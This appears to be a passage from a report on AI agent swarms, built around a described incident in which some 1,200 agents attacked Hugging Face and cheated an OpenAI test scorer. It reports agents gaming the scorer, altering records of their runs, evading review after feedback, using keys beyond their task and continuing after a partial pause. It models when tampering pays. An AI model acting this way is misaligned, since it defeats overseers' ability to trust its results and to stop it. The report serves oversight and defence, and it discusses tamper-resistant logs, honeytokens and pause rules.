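It is impractical to work out how each of 1,200 agents responds to each of the others. In a mean field game, each agent instead makes its best choice given a summary of what the others are doing, such as how many are attacking. The game is solved when those choices produce the same summary that the agents responded to. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) applied this method to the attack on Hugging Face.

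The agents could already produce their flags but worried that the scorer would check how they had got them. Let π be the probability they give to such a check. An agent that doesn't attack expects to pass with probability 1 − π. By attacking, it may manage to alter the record of its run and pass for certain, which happens at a rate r. It may also get caught and score nothing, at a rate that it believes to be c. Altering the record improves its chance of passing by π, while getting caught costs it 1 − π. Attacking is therefore worthwhile when

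πr > (1 − π)c

which is the same as π > c/(c + r). If c is 1 and r is 3, agents attack once they think a check is more than 25% likely. In the full model, r also includes some weight on helping others, so it grows with the number of agents on the board.

| Change to the game | Predicted effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Convince agents that nobody will check (π = 0) | No agent attacks, whatever r and c are | The test can no longer detect cheating |
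| Put the record out of reach (r = 0) | No agent attacks unless it is certain of a check, provided c is above 0 | Logs that agents can't alter, and strict limits on permissions |
| Make agents expect to get caught (c rises from 1 to 9) | The threshold rises from 25% to 75% | Detection has to be real, and agents have to believe in it |

The model implies that the more firmly agents believe in a check, the more they gain by tampering with the evidence, which is a problem for anyone who relies on checks alone. Making OpenAI's lenient scorer strict wouldn't have stopped the July agents, because they acted on what they believed.

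Graber favours putting the record out of agents' reach, because this works even if nobody knows what the agents believe. A United Nations scientific panel on AI also recommends tamper-resistant logging. To raise c, a company could plant honeytokens, decoy logins that no legitimate task needs and that trigger an alert when used. Agents that watch others attack for days without consequences will lower their estimate of c, so some alerts must lead to visible action. But visible action also teaches agents what to avoid. Graber cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which agents that received feedback after getting caught evaded the next review more often.

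The model only partly describes the incident. METR's published timeline covers 1,206 agents. Among agents on the board, the share attacking stayed near 22% for 32 hours, then rose to about 92% over roughly 13 hours. The basic model couldn't reproduce that plateau. A later version matched five of the six features Graber tested. Its agents held different beliefs about the scorer and responded to six discoveries posted on the board, but they did not influence one another.

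This favours the explanation that agents joined because the exploits worked rather than because their peers had joined. It is not proof, because Graber took the times of the discoveries from the record. A few coordinating agents and their assistants had made those discoveries, and the model covers only the hundreds of agents that responded.

Rules enforced by software may also work where instructions fail. Graber cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which publicly stated, automatically enforced rules suppressed collusion between agents, while prohibiting it in their prompts did not.

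### Testing, limiting and pausing a group

Testing agents as a group can show which rule of interaction causes a problem. In the herding experiment described in *Agentic Microphysics*, agents saw 48 news stories in random order and chose almost entirely from the first few. Likes affected only which of those they chose, and many likes helped a story no more than a few did. Giving each agent a different order would therefore have addressed the main cause, while the obvious remedy of hiding the likes would not. The agents had no memory, so the result may not hold for agents that remember which stories were popular.

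Such tests need many agents because each run of an entire group provides only one observation. If a group fails in 5% of runs, testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since 0.95^59 is about 0.05. With 1,200 agents in each run, testing a single configuration takes 70,800 agents. A developer may also want to vary what agents can see, the order in which they act and the mix of models.

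Testers also need to measure coordination, not just count messages. They can compare a connected group with the same number of isolated agents, or remove messages and see which decisions change. For the July records, Graber suggests checking whether agents that had received assignments from a coordinator attacked sooner than agents without assignments that reached the board at the same hour with the same budget left. Only METR or OpenAI could check this, because the published timeline doesn't list assignments.

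A simpler safeguard is to limit the size of connected groups. In the shared-shortcut example, splitting the 1,200 agents into 12 groups of 100 with no contact between groups would lower the average number of agents with the shortcut from 839 to about 114. The split would slow the spread of useful discoveries just as much.

When prevention fails, someone has to be able to stop the agents. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late June, by contrast, staff let a flagged run continue. OpenAI found that its current monitoring, which did not cover the July test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But under a strict rule, a false alarm can interrupt thousands of legitimate runs, which makes it tempting to relax the rule after a few mistakes.

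A pause also has to reach the whole group. By Graber's count, 370 of the 1,206 runs ended around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including those of leading coordinators, yet the remaining agents carried on. A week later, other agents used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. Operators therefore need to cancel keys and close channels as well as stop instances.

Stopping agents outside a company's own network is harder. Joseph told Harvard Magazine that it would require tracing the harm to an agent, finding the hardware and the person responsible, and having some means to force a shutdown. If the agent were running in a foreign data centre, investigators might find it and still be unable to shut it down.

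### Who should govern the shared environment?

Bariach and Law argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) that training safe agents is essential but not enough. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten bring home a full catch. If nobody punishes the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Well-behaved agents could likewise lose business to worse-behaved ones, as happened in the simulation by Willis and colleagues when users copied whichever agents earned most.

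Bariach and Law conclude that researchers should invest as much in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. Their case is strongest for open markets and networks, where nobody can choose all the participants. It is weaker for the July incident, because one company owned the models, the tests and the store, and could have changed any of them.

Agents without reliable rules have been compared to people in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign powerful enough to enforce the peace. The main objection to creating such a power over the agents' environment is that whoever runs the registry, the logs and the off switch can also exclude competitors or watch their customers. In November 2025, for example, Amazon sent the AI company Perplexity a cease-and-desist demand over its shopping agent, Comet. A shop has legitimate reasons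 to control automated visitors, but it may also want to keep out a rival's assistant.

AI companies already have much of this power. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* points out that they largely define both the risks and the terms on which outsiders may examine them. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, want democratic institutions to govern agents, with continuous oversight because periodic reviews are too slow. Democratic control would make abuse less likely, but central enforcement would still depend on concentrated power.

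Central control may also miss many agents. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) is a public guide to training small models to communicate in groups, and its example costs about $50 to run. Rules that apply only to a few large developers won't cover everyone who follows the guide.

### What useful swarms would lose

The July incident also showed that agents could sustain days of coordinated work, which prompted Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) to try similar coordination for scientific research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they gave swarms of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in what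 they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

They also describe a much larger effort from September 2026, in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. A strict limit on group size could have prevented this work.

Groups of agents can also develop good habits. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, describes nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories that published 936 studies in 12 weeks. The agents criticised one another's plans and publicly withdrew mistaken claims, and one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers reran experiments and found errors that weren't visible in the text. Two AI judges rated the agents'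 papers above comparable human papers for rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) but below them for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). AI judges may favour writing like their own, which makes the gap in rigour less certain.

Like the July agents, these agents had a shared channel and their own norms. But they could make honest progress on their tasks, and reviewers could test a claim by running the code, whereas no agent in July could check its beliefs about the scorer and then report back. People also chose the general directions and set the budgets. Safeguards that preserve these conditions would hinder science less than a ban on communication, but supervisors and scientists would still have more output than they can read.

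### Laws and standards for interacting agents

Judging by legal and policy writing from 2026, the law still has few rules specific to groups of agents. In April, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argued in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that rules on authority, negligence, consent and record-keeping assume human conduct. In their view, compliance frameworks also have no mechanism for risks spread across several agents, where one agent's mistake can lead another to take an irreversible action before anyone reviews the chain.

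Kolt (2026) starts from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. He warns that the usual ways to keep human agents honest, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to establish who is liable for them. Otsuka and colleagues found that technical standards for tracing permissions through a chain of agents are also incomplete.

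Artzt and deVadoss would place legal duties on whichever organisation lets an agent act without prior human review. Before the agent acts, the organisation would have to define its authority, and the parties involved would agree who is responsible for what. Above certain thresholds, a person with enough information, authority and time to stop the decision would have to review it. This is feasible for a single agent deciding on a loan. But on the July board, agents posted about one message every nine seconds in the first three hours, so a reviewer could not have approved each one and would have needed the power to pause the whole group.
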